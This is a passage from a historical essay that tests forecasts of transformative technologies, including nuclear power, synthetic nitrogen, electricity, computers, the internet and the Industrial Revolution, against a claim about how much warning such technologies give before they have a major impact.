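Fission took much longer to become a significant source of electricity. An experimental reactor in Idaho powered four light bulbs in December 1951. The Soviet Union connected a small station to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, though the plant's main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. The first full-scale American station followed in 1957.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some people have since argued that he meant fusion, but he didn't say so. Others in the industry were more careful. In 1951 General Electric's research director had called atomic power an exceptionally costly way to get energy. In January 1939, when Strauss was a banker, Szilard had told him about fission and said he expected bombs but doubted that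 nuclear power would pay.

Official forecasts became much too high in the early 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency expected between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, construction costs rose steeply, and American utilities cancelled many of their orders even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Researchers still disagree about how much of the cost was due to regulation. France built many reactors to standard designs and by 1985 got about two thirds of its electricity from them, so technical problems alone do not explain the shortfall.

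### Scoring the weapon and the power station

The weapon's warning interval starts with Roosevelt's committee, and the power station's with the first American project for a power reactor.

| | Weapon | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1939 | 1946 |
| First working version | July 1945 | 1951 |
| Major impact | August 1945 | About 1985, in France |
| Warning interval | 6 years | 39 years |
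| Rollout interval | 3 weeks | 34 years |

For the bomb, Christiano's test depends on what informed people outside the project thought in August 1942, three years before the impact. Many physicists would have accepted that a bomb was possible some day, but few outside the Allied programmes had reason to expect one during the war. Inside those programmes, the weapon was already "planned" and close to "dated", a stage it fully reached with Groves's forecast in December 1944. The bomb therefore supports the claim if we consider what insiders expected, but counts against it if we consider almost everyone else, including the German physicists who understood fission best. Even the insiders had little warning, since the best physicists would have reassured anyone who asked them in 1936, nine years before Hiroshima.

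Nuclear weapons contradict the narrower claim that first versions are too poor to matter much. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima 21 days after the first nuclear explosion. The claim holds only if one dates the major impact to the hydrogen bomb, or counts Fermi's half-watt reactor as the first version. Wartime secrecy and spending help explain the speed, because the army built the factories, trained the bomber crews and chose the targets before it knew the weapon would work.

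Nuclear power easily passes both tests, because informed people expected a large effect decades before it came, and the first reactors were useless as power stations. The electricity "too cheap to meter" that Lewis Strauss promised never arrived.

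## Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and intensive farming takes it out of the soil faster than natural processes replace it. Synthetic fertiliser makes up the difference with nitrogen that factories take from the air. In the earlier cases, people had a machine or a weapon in mind and argued about whether it would work. With fertiliser, people recognised the need before they had a practical way to meet it. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of nitrogen, when nobody had an affordable way of getting it from the air.

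### Crookes's arithmetic

William Crookes, the discoverer of thallium, gave the warning in a speech at Bristol in September 1898. Thomas Malthus had argued a century earlier that population tends to outgrow food, but Crookes's *Address of the President before the British Association* gave figures and a date. Crookes was concerned only with "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent, and feared that races who lived on other grains would squeeze them out of existence. He counted 516.5 million bread-eaters, up from 371 million in 1871. The table shows the main steps in his argument, with a total for 1931 taken from a note to the reprinted address in *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917).

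| Step | Crookes's figure |
| --- | --- |
| Wheat land in 1898 | 163 million acres |
| Most that farmers could add | 100 million acres |
| Average yield | 12.7 bushels an acre |
| Largest possible harvest | 3,340 million bushels |
| Bread-eaters in 1931 | About 746 million |
| Wheat for each, including seed | 4.5 bushels a year |
| Wheat needed in 1931 | 3,357 million bushels |

Crookes expected that after 1931 more bread would have to come from higher yields. At Rothamsted, an experimental farm north of London, a field had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure. Over the next thirteen years, it received 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre each year, along with other minerals, and averaged 36.4 bushels. Crookes calculated that each extra bushel took 23 pounds of nitrate, so raising the world's average yield to 20 bushels an acre would take 12 million tons of nitrate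 a year.

Almost all the world's nitrate came from a desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. The deposits held 50 million tons on a generous estimate, enough for about four years at the new rate. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," Crookes said, by learning to fix nitrogen, or bind it into compounds that plants can use.

He also suggested a way to make nitrate from air, having shown in 1892 that air burns in a strong electric current and gives off nitrogen compounds. From a later experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he calculated that making a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. He put the cost at £26 a ton with electricity from steam engines, but at no more than £5 with power from Niagara Falls, compared with £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate. He added that Niagara alone could power production of the whole 12 million tons without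 losing much of its flow. He was badly wrong about this, since by his own figures it would need about 19 gigawatts day and night, several times what the entire river could supply.

The warning reached the public at once, and within days The Spectator was comparing it with the economist Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction of a coal famine. The Spectator's *Population and Food-Supply* treated the subject seriously but expressed a preference for a whole address on telepathy, another of Crookes's interests.

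### Burning the air

Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air, but plants can't use it in that form. The two atoms in each molecule share a triple bond almost twice as strong as the bond in oxygen. The few things that break it include lightning and the bacteria in the roots of clover and beans.

The electric-arc process imitates lightning. Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde opened the first successful factory in Norway in 1905, seven years after the speech. They used a magnet to spread an electric arc into a disc of flame at about 3,000 °C and blew air through it. At that temperature, a little of the nitrogen combines with oxygen. The product breaks down if it cools slowly, so they chilled it quickly to about 1,000 °C, then turned it into nitric acid and finally into calcium nitrate, a fertiliser.

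The process worked, but it used most of its electricity to heat air that came out unchanged. It could compete only beside a large waterfall whose power had few other customers. Norway had several such waterfalls, but Britain and Germany had almost none.

### Haber's synthesis

Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe in Germany, combined nitrogen with hydrogen instead. The product is ammonia, which farmers can use as fertiliser once a factory has turned it into a salt:

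N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that ammonia also breaks down into the two gases. Heat speeds up the reaction in both directions but favours the breakdown. A hot mixture therefore ends up with hardly any ammonia, and a cool one barely reacts. Ekstrand (1920) recounts in *Award ceremony speech* that Haber began a systematic study in 1904 at about 1,000 °C and found only traces of ammonia.

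High pressure and a catalyst could each improve on this. High pressure favours ammonia because four volumes of the starting gases turn into two of ammonia. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, allows the gases to react at a lower temperature. Haber did not pursue high pressure seriously until 1907, when the physical chemist Walther Nernst publicly disputed his measurements and Haber repeated them under pressure to defend himself. With his assistant Robert Le Rossignol he then built an apparatus that ran at 150 to 200 atmospheres and about 500 °C. It cooled the gas to remove the ammonia and recirculated the rest, so a small yield on each pass no longer mattered. In July 1909 they demonstrated it to the chemical company BASF.

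### Bosch's engineering

BASF assigned Carl Bosch, a chemist who had trained in metallurgy, to build a factory. *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932) describes three problems: how to get cheap hydrogen, find a practical catalyst and build a vessel that could withstand the process. Bosch's team got the hydrogen from coal and steam. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms, and BASF had bought it up. After about 20,000 tests, the team settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. Factories still use catalysts of this kind.

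The vessel was the hardest part. The first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch looked at the steel under a microscope and found that hot hydrogen had soaked in, removed the carbon that made it strong and left it brittle. No affordable metal he tried could keep the hydrogen out.

In 1911 Carl Bosch solved the problem of hydrogen damaging the steel reactor by giving the hydrogen a way out. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick outer jacket withstood the pressure. The lining still turned brittle, but the jacket held it in place. Hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could do any damage.

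The factory at Oppau on the Rhine opened in September 1913. According to *haberbosch process* (2018), it was making 20 tonnes of ammonia a day in 1914, whereas Haber's apparatus had made about 125 millilitres an hour five years earlier. Output had grown roughly 10,000-fold.

Ekstrand puts the Haber-Bosch process's electricity use at half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram of ammonia. This is less than a hundredth of what Crookes had calculated for the electric arc to fix the same amount of nitrogen. The Haber-Bosch process also needed a great deal of coal. Nitrate made from its ammonia cost about the same as Norwegian nitrate, but a country could produce it without waterfalls to generate electricity.

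### Explosives

Nitric acid is also the starting point for most military explosives. Crookes had mentioned this mainly as a waste of good fertiliser. Germany had been buying about a third of Chile's nitrate exports when war came in 1914 and the British navy cut off the supply. The German army had planned for a short war and had no replacement ready. That autumn Bosch promised the government that BASF would convert ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, and the Oppau plant was doing so by May 1915. A much bigger plant at Leuna followed in 1917.

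In 1917 Crookes repeated estimates that Germany was making 300,000 tons of ammonia a year by this method. The figure was almost certainly too high, because the same estimates implied 30,000 tons for 1913, when Oppau had run for only a few months. Coal gas and a third way of fixing nitrogen, the cyanamide process, also supplied a large share of Germany's nitrogen. But without synthetic nitrogen of some kind, Germany would probably have run short of shells long before 1918. Its farmers fared much worse than its army, which took nitrogen that would otherwise have gone on their fields.

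Britain had heard Crookes's warning first but done very little. Lord Rhondda, the food minister, wrote in his introduction to Crookes's book that "we lacked nothing but the foresight and the will".

### How the forecast turned out

Crookes correctly predicted that the world would need far more nitrogen than it could mine, and that chemists would get it from the air. He backed the electric arc process, which was a reasonable choice on the evidence of 1898 but the wrong one. The Norwegian company that used it switched to ammonia in the late 1920s.

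His date was badly wrong. In 1931 the world had so much wheat that prices had collapsed. Farmers in the main exporting countries had ploughed more land, and few of them used synthetic nitrogen, so it contributed little to the surplus.

Henry Rew, a government statistician who added a chapter to the 1917 edition, put the world's wheat area before the war at 273 million acres and concluded that it had already passed Crookes's limit. This comparison probably overstates Crookes's error, since Rew's total seems to include India and other countries whose 40 million acres Crookes had left out. Even so, farmers had added about 70 million acres in sixteen years, and they would go on to add more. Crookes had estimated that Canada would have at most 12 million acres of wheat by 1923, but it had 13 million by 1915. Drought-resistant wheat and better dry-farming methods had opened up land that he had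 ruled out.

Crookes also underestimated how much yields could rise with the supplies already available. German farmers, helped considerably by Chilean nitrate, raised yields from 19 to 29 bushels an acre between the 1880s and the 1900s. Chile's deposits did not run out, and the country still mines them. Crookes expected the United States to import wheat within a generation, but it remains a major exporter.

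### Feeding half the world

After the First World War the process spread to other industrial countries, but its use grew most after 1945. The United States had built ten ammonia plants for explosives during the Second World War, and many of them were later used to make fertiliser. Natural gas replaced coal as a cheaper source of hydrogen. From the 1960s farmers in Asia and Latin America planted short-stemmed wheat and rice, which could take heavy doses of nitrogen without growing too tall and falling over. World use of nitrogen fertiliser rose from about 4 million tonnes of nitrogen in 1950 to about 80 million in the late 1980s. *History of the Haber process* puts the demand for synthetic ammonia early this century at more than 100 million tons a year.

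*How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that this nitrogen fed 48% of humanity. The geographer Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at about 40%. Such estimates compare today's harvests with what the same land could yield without synthetic nitrogen. The world could manage with less of it if people ate less meat and grew more beans, so the figures don't mean that half of humanity would otherwise starve. Still, no other twentieth-century invention has a clearer claim to a major impact. Many of the people it feeds live mainly on rice, and Crookes had left them out of his calculation.

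### Did the forecast cause the invention?

Crookes called his speech a warning rather than a prophecy, and he wanted chemists to act on it. If they did, the forecast helped bring about what it predicted. The timing is consistent with this. In 1900 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told BASF that he could make ammonia over hot iron, but Bosch, then a new employee, showed that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron. In 1901 Henry Le Chatelier tried the reaction under pressure in France and gave up after an explosion. Haber started work on it in 1904.

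The timing can also be explained without Crookes's speech. Crookes himself said that people had been trying to fix nitrogen for years, and the Science History Institute's *Fritz Haber* describes it as a goal "long sought by chemists". Work on cyanamide began in Germany in 1895. German industry had its own reasons to worry about depending on Chile for nitrate, and chemists had only recently learned to calculate how heat and pressure affect a reaction. Haber first took up ammonia after an inquiry from a firm in Vienna, and moved on to high pressure because of his quarrel with Nernst. Johnson (2023), in *The Social Side of a Scientific Breakthrough*, attributes the technology's rapid spread to the war, which made ammonia vital for both food and explosives.

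Crookes probably drew money and talent into the field, especially into the arc process he had recommended. He is unlikely to have brought the ammonia process forward by more than a few years.

A forecast that directs research still counts as warning under Christiano's claim, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can predict inventions, because it succeeds partly by persuading people to build them. The famine Crookes predicted for 1931 never came, mainly because new land prevented the shortage, so his prediction can't be excused as one that failed because people heeded the warning.

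### Scoring the case

The ammonia process counts as "planned" from 1908, when BASF agreed to fund Haber's work. Synthetic nitrogen in general counts as planned from a few years earlier, when the first companies were set up to make it by burning air. The dates of major impact are approximate.

| | Explosives | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1908 | 1908 |
| First working version | 1909 | 1909 |
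| Major impact | About 1916 | About 1960 |
| Warning interval | 8 years | 52 years |
| Rollout interval | 7 years | 51 years |

Crookes's speech is classed as "argued" because he supported his forecast with a mechanism, an experiment and a price. He expected the need for synthetic fertiliser about thirty years too early, so the speech is not also classed as "dated".

Synthetic nitrogen passes Christiano's test as a source of food, with decades to spare, and also as a source of explosives. Haber announced his results in 1910, and by 1913 any industrial chemist could have explained what the process would mean for a country under blockade, but the German general staff had apparently not consulted one.

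## Electric power, computers and the internet

Electric power, computers and the internet are general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry can use once people have worked out how. Forecasters therefore had to predict whether each technology would arrive, what people would do with it, and how long they would need to reorganise their work around it. They had less to predict about ammonia, because chemists knew its uses before they could make it cheaply.

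### Edison's promise

In September 1878 Thomas Edison told a reporter that he could run thousands of small electric lights from one machine. Existing machines could run only about ten lights, each far too bright for a house. In the New York Sun article *Edison's Newest Marvel*, he promised to light all of lower Manhattan and said the public would see the lights within weeks. He said the same wire would also bring power for lifts and sewing machines, and heat for cooking.

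Edison's announcement attracted investors, who formed a company in October 1878, so electric power counts as "planned" from that year, although he needed another year to make a lamp that lasted. According to the Edison Papers, a scholarly edition of his records, a survey of his chosen district in 1880 found about 18,000 gas jets, 90 lifts and 80 sewing machines. His Pearl Street station began service on 4 September 1882. The station and its underground cables cost more than half a million dollars, and the company charged nobody for electricity until early 1883. cultureNOW's *Pearl Street Station* puts the initial load at 400 lamps and 82 customers.

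People eventually adopted every use Edison named, but much later than he implied. The Sun's article put the cost of electric light at about a twentieth that of gas, but Pearl Street's price was roughly the same as gas. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied homes had it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Edison also backed direct current, which could not travel much more than a mile economically, and his competitors' alternating current had largely won by the end of the 1890s.

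### Rebuilding the factory

A typical nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines below. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop every machine in a room.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories adopted electric motors in three stages. In the 1880s factory owners began replacing the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In the 1890s some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last stage, unit drive, put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

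Driving machines in groups with electric motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was never the main attraction. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and run cranes overhead. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools.

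Engineers therefore knew how electricity would raise productivity, and roughly by how much in a single factory, long before the gains appeared in national figures. The figures below come from Devine, except the electric share in 1919, which comes from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of power for driving factory machines | Factory output per hour of work (1899 = 100) |
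| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He attributed the delay in productivity gains to the cost of rebuilding factories. Attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shafts brought little benefit, and the large gains required a new layout and often a new building. Owners had good reason to use sound factories until they wore out, and many firms built new plants only in the investment boom of the 1920s. Some economists expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons.

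The best evidence that the surge had a general cause is how widely it spread. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital.

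Other things changed in the same period. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to use labour well. Large utilities had also made electricity much cheaper. The cost of rebuilding factories convincingly explains the delay, but it leaves open how much of the productivity surge electricity would have caused by itself.

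### Five computers

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She saw that a machine following rules could work on any symbols, including musical notes, and suggested that it might compose music. She also set out, step by step, how it could calculate a difficult series of numbers. The computer therefore counts as "argued" a century before ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, ran in 1945. In the 1950s researchers in Illinois used a computer to compose a string quartet. Lovelace gave no date, and her notes had little influence on the engineers who built the first computers.

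A much more famous forecast is probably a myth. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is said to have predicted in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society's *Watson Sr* calls the quotation "probably apocryphal". Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, cites IBM's explanation that people misunderstood remarks that Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., made about a single model, the IBM 701, at the company's annual meeting on 28 April 1953. The profile *Watson Jr* quotes him as saying that IBM had taken its plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and "came home with orders for 18".

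Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, really did underestimate the need for computers in this way. In a 1946 remark quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015), he thought it very possible that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems the country would give it. His estimate was reasonable if computers were only for the scientific calculations people then did by hand. Darwin knew how fast the machines would be, but he did not foresee their use for payrolls, airline bookings or word processing.

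### Automation, chips and networks

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automatic machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, and warned that they would cause worse unemployment than the Depression of the 1930s. He was about right on the timing, since General Motors was using an industrial robot by 1961 and thousands of firms had computers a few years later. But he was wrong about unemployment, which was 3.5% in the United States in 1969, compared with about 25% in 1933.

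John Diebold, a business consultant in his twenties, was more cautious in *Automation* (1952). He argued that firms would gain little by mechanising each existing step and would have to redesign their products and processes. Factory owners had learned much the same lesson from electric motors. Diebold also expected computers to take over much office paperwork. He was right about the office, since banks and insurers were among the first large commercial users of computers. However, the automatic factory of his subtitle is still unusual.

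The most precise forecast came from Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points showing the number of components on the most economical chip between 1959 and 1964. The number was doubling every year. Ten more doublings from about 64 components in 1965 gave his forecast of about 65,000 for 1975. The densest memory chips came close to that number by 1975, and Moore then lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years.

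Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, also expected home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. He gave no dates for these, and thought the biggest potential lay in large systems. Hobbyists were buying home computer kits by 1975, carmakers fitted electronic engine controls within a few years, and the first commercial handheld mobile phone went on sale in 1983. Moore's forecast for chips counts as "dated", a grade given to few forecasts in the earlier cases. He was extending a regular trend, and chip makers later used that trend to set their own targets. This may help explain why forecasts about computing have come true unusually often.

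Computer networks were forecast in similar detail. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor had both directed computer research at ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In April 1968 they published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which describes how ARPA's planned network of 14 computers of different types would work. A small computer at each site would break the traffic into short messages, pass them on and correct errors. Many users could then share a line, because each needed it only in bursts. Licklider and Taylor expected a "network of networks" whose communities would form around common interests instead of location.

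They also estimated that an hour online would cost about $16 at 1968 prices, roughly the hourly cost of flying between Boston and Washington for a day of meetings. The price of computing had been halving every two years, so three halvings by 1974 would cut the processor's share of that cost from $5 to about 63 cents. But they worried that the price of sending data was falling much more slowly. They thought working networks might reach a critical size in as little as six years "if everyone got onto the bandwagon".

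ARPA's network sent its first message in October 1969, and the receiving computer crashed after two letters. By 1974 the network linked a few dozen sites, and researchers used it heavily for email. Most of the public did not go online until the second half of the 1990s. Electronic messages did replace most letters, as Licklider and Taylor had expected, but business travel, which they had expected to decline, kept growing for decades. They also predicted that unemployment would disappear for ever because everyone would be busy adapting software to new computers. Wiener had predicted that similar machines would cause mass unemployment. Neither forecast came true.

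### The productivity paradox

Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity growth slowed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark led economists to study why the expected gains had not appeared in the statistics.

The productivity figures available in the late 1990s showed slow growth. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that output per hour grew by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1% from 1950 to 1972. Economists offered three explanations. The statistics might be missing improvements in quality, computers might be oversold, or firms might still be learning to use them. The economist Daniel Sichel added that computers were still too small a part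 of the economy to raise growth much. By his figures, hardware and software together contributed only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993.

David had favoured the third explanation since 1989. He thought computers, like electric motors, would pay off once firms had changed their skills, methods and organisation. He also coined the term "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age, for seeing a bright distant future clearly while missing nearby obstacles.

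Productivity growth then recovered. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year over the next decade, according to official figures that have since been revised upwards. Stephen Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. Large retailers, for example, had reorganised their ordering, warehouses and deliveries around computers. The recovery fitted David's account well, although he had not said when it would start.

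Growth in output per hour was back near 1.5% a year from about 2005 to 2019. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls this early slowdown disappointing and asks whether computers brought benefits for only ten years. A decade of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% still leaves output per hour about 16% higher, and that gain remains after growth slows. But David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s with starting an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The computer boom was much shorter, so the comparison with electricity explained the delay before the boom better than what came after it.

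### The Web as a partial surprise

The World Wide Web combined two old ideas, computer networks and hypertext, in which a reader follows links from one document to another. Vannevar Bush wrongly dismissed long-range missiles in 1945, but that same year he anticipated hypertext in an article about a desk that would store a person's documents on microfilm and link them in trails. Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s, and by 1968 Doug Engelbart's group in California was calling up files on screen with a mouse. Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the Web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1993 a browser called Mosaic made the Web easy to use for people without technical training.

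Large companies expected people to go online, but mostly planned for services other than the internet. In December 1994 Time Warner began testing an interactive television service in Florida, and Microsoft was preparing its own online service for paying members. On 26 May 1995 Bill Gates, Microsoft's head, sent senior staff a memo titled *The Internet Tidal Wave* (Gates, 1995). In a passage quoted in Fortune's *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo Microsoft boss Satya Nadella* (2023), he called the internet "the most important single development" since the IBM PC of 1981. He complained that in ten hours of browsing he had found no files in a Microsoft format.

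The 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo a seminal document* (2020) treats Gates's 1995 memo as confirmation that he was late to recognise the internet's promise. Few companies had more reason to watch computing than Microsoft, yet it was only then reorganising around a network that had existed for 25 years. It was only a couple of years late, though, and its browser soon overtook Netscape's, the early leader. Some well-informed people were still sceptical. In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used the internet for years, argued in *Newsweek* that it would not replace shops or newspapers.

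Forecasters had even less idea how the Web would make money. Licklider and Taylor assumed that users would pay for the computing they used, as they did for telephone calls. In 1998 the start-up GoTo.com began auctioning places in its search results, so that a florist could bid to appear when someone searched for "roses" and pay only if that person clicked. That same year Google's founders criticised search engines funded by advertising, but they later adopted a version of the auction. In 2024 Google earned nearly $200 billion from advertising on its search and related services.

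No one planned social media either. In 1968 Licklider and Taylor forecast online communities, but they pictured professionals working on shared problems. They did not anticipate companies that would publish whatever their users wrote, rank it to hold people's attention, and sell advertising beside it. They also hoped that networks would make people's relationships depend less on who happened to be nearby, but Facebook, which opened in 2004, first grew by connecting students at the same university.

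Forecasters were no better at predicting which companies would succeed. Edison lost control of his electrical business in a merger in 1892, and the American telephone company AT&T turned down a chance to take over ARPA's network in the early 1970s. Even an investor who perfectly foresaw the internet's importance in 1995 could not have bought shares in Google or Facebook then, because neither company existed.

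### Scoring the three technologies

The table dates the impact of electricity to the surge in manufacturing. It dates the impact of computers and the internet together, to the faster growth of the late 1990s, because their effects on productivity are hard to separate.

| | Electric power | Computers | Internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1878 | 1943 (army contract for ENIAC) | 1966 (ARPA funding) |
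| First working version | 1882 | 1945 | 1969 |
| Major impact | 1920s | Late 1990s | Late 1990s |
| Warning interval | About 45 years | About 55 years | About 30 years |
| Rollout interval | About 40 years | About 50 years | About 30 years |

Electricity and computers easily pass Christiano's test. Each was in wide use three years before it affected productivity, and even most economists who puzzled over Solow's remark thought it plausible that computers would have a large effect. The internet also passes if its impact came in about 1998, because Gates wrote his memo three years earlier. It is less clear whether the Web alone passes. Few executives had heard of it in 1992, and by 1995 it was upsetting the plans of the world's largest software company, though it had not yet measurably affected the economy.

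The narrower claim about first versions also fits these dates, with one possible exception from the Second World War. In February 1944 British codebreakers began using Colossus, an electronic machine built to attack a German cipher, and its results helped Allied commanders before the Normandy landings that June. If Colossus counts as a computer, the rollout interval for military use was about four months. However, it did only one kind of job, and its separate effect on the war is hard to measure because the codebreakers were already reading some of the same traffic by slower methods. Its existence stayed secret until the 1970s.

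## The Industrial Revolution

Between about 1760 and 1850 the Industrial Revolution turned Britain from a country of farms and workshops into one of coal mines, factories and railways. It also began the long rise in incomes in today's rich countries. Inventors and investors planned many of its machines, but the leading economists of the time believed that growth would eventually stop. The Industrial Revolution is therefore the strongest candidate for an economic transformation that nobody foresaw.

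### Three economists and the limits of land

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described how growth would end. Once a country had the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed, workers would compete for jobs until wages were barely enough to keep their numbers steady. Competition between owners of capital would also push profits as low as they could go. Smith thought perhaps no country had reached this point, though Holland seemed to be getting close.

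In *Of the Profits of Stock*, a chapter republished by AdamSmithWorks, Smith also observed that England's wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII. Elsewhere he hoped that people's efforts to better their condition would keep England progressing "in all future times". But he gave no sign of expecting ordinary incomes to multiply.

Thomas Malthus was gloomier. His *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) was a reply to William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected society to improve without limit. Malthus supposed that Britain had seven million people and enough food for them. If the population doubled every 25 years, as it had in America, while farmers added food for seven million more in each period, after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and late marriage to prevent this by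 holding numbers down. He concluded that any rise in living standards would lead people to have more children, and that the larger population would then bring standards down again.

David Ricardo made the argument about land more exact in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He reasoned that a growing population would have to farm poorer soil, where each bushel takes more work. Food would cost more, so employers would have to pay higher wages just to keep workers fed, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. According to the HET Website, the economists of this school thought trade and technical progress might postpone this "stationary state" but could not prevent it.

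In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery and admitted he had been wrong to think it always benefited workers. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and gets back £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half his workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people even though he is no poorer.

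Ricardo added that real inventions come into use gradually, and that cheaper goods would let people save more and eventually employ more workers. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad. He took machines seriously but did not think they could remove the limit set by land.

### What coal changed

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley argues that the three economists accurately described the only kind of economy anyone had known. He calls it an "organic" economy, in which nearly everything people use comes from plants and animals. Even iron and pottery depended on the land, because furnaces and kilns burned wood or charcoal. Making more wool or iron required more pasture or woodland, so every industry competed with farmers for the same land.

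Coal provided heat without using woodland. In a shorter account for VoxEU, Wrigley says that matching Britain's mid-nineteenth-century iron output with charcoal would have required covering the whole country with trees. Motion still came mostly from the muscles of people and animals, who also depended on the land for food. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could power machines as well. The figures below are for England and Wales, with coal's share calculated from Wrigley's totals.

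| Years | Energy used per year (thousand terajoules) | Share from coal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1561–70 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835 | 92% |

Coal was therefore already the country's main source of energy when Smith wrote, and he knew that manufacturers gathered near the coalfields. Coal use per person roughly doubled every fifty years for three centuries, but nobody at the time had the figures to see this steady trend, and it was hard to guess where it would lead. James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work the same month Smith's book came out.

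Historians disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution coal explains. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's book, raises the questions of why English society encouraged markets and why people responded by innovating. If these social factors mattered as much as coal, the revolution was even harder to predict, because a forecaster who fully understood coal would still have missed much of the cause.

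### Growth too slow to notice

Economic historians now estimate that British output per head grew by only about 0.4% a year between 1760 and 1830, and by about 1% a year for most of the rest of the nineteenth century. Over a working life of forty years, incomes rise by 17% at the first rate and by half at the second.

A gain of 4% in a decade is easy to miss when a bad harvest can do far more damage in a single year. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1798 and 1800. Britain was also at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. Until about 1840, workers' real wages grew more slowly than output. Total output grew much faster than output per head, but most of the increase supported a larger population.

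Before Britain's first census in 1801, people could not agree on whether the population was growing. Around 1780 the writer Richard Price argued that the population of England and Wales had fallen by about a quarter since 1688, when it had risen. Adam Smith repeated a common belief that Britain's population would take at least 500 years to double. According to AdamSmithWorks, Gregory King, a pioneer of population statistics, had thought it would probably take 600. England's population doubled within sixty years of Smith's book.

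Smith understood why slow progress is hard to see. He wrote that people who compare two nearby dates often notice no improvement, and that the decline of one trade or district can make them suspect the whole country is decaying. For over a century, he said, hardly five years had gone by without a book or pamphlet claiming to prove that England was getting poorer, and many of the writers were honest and intelligent.

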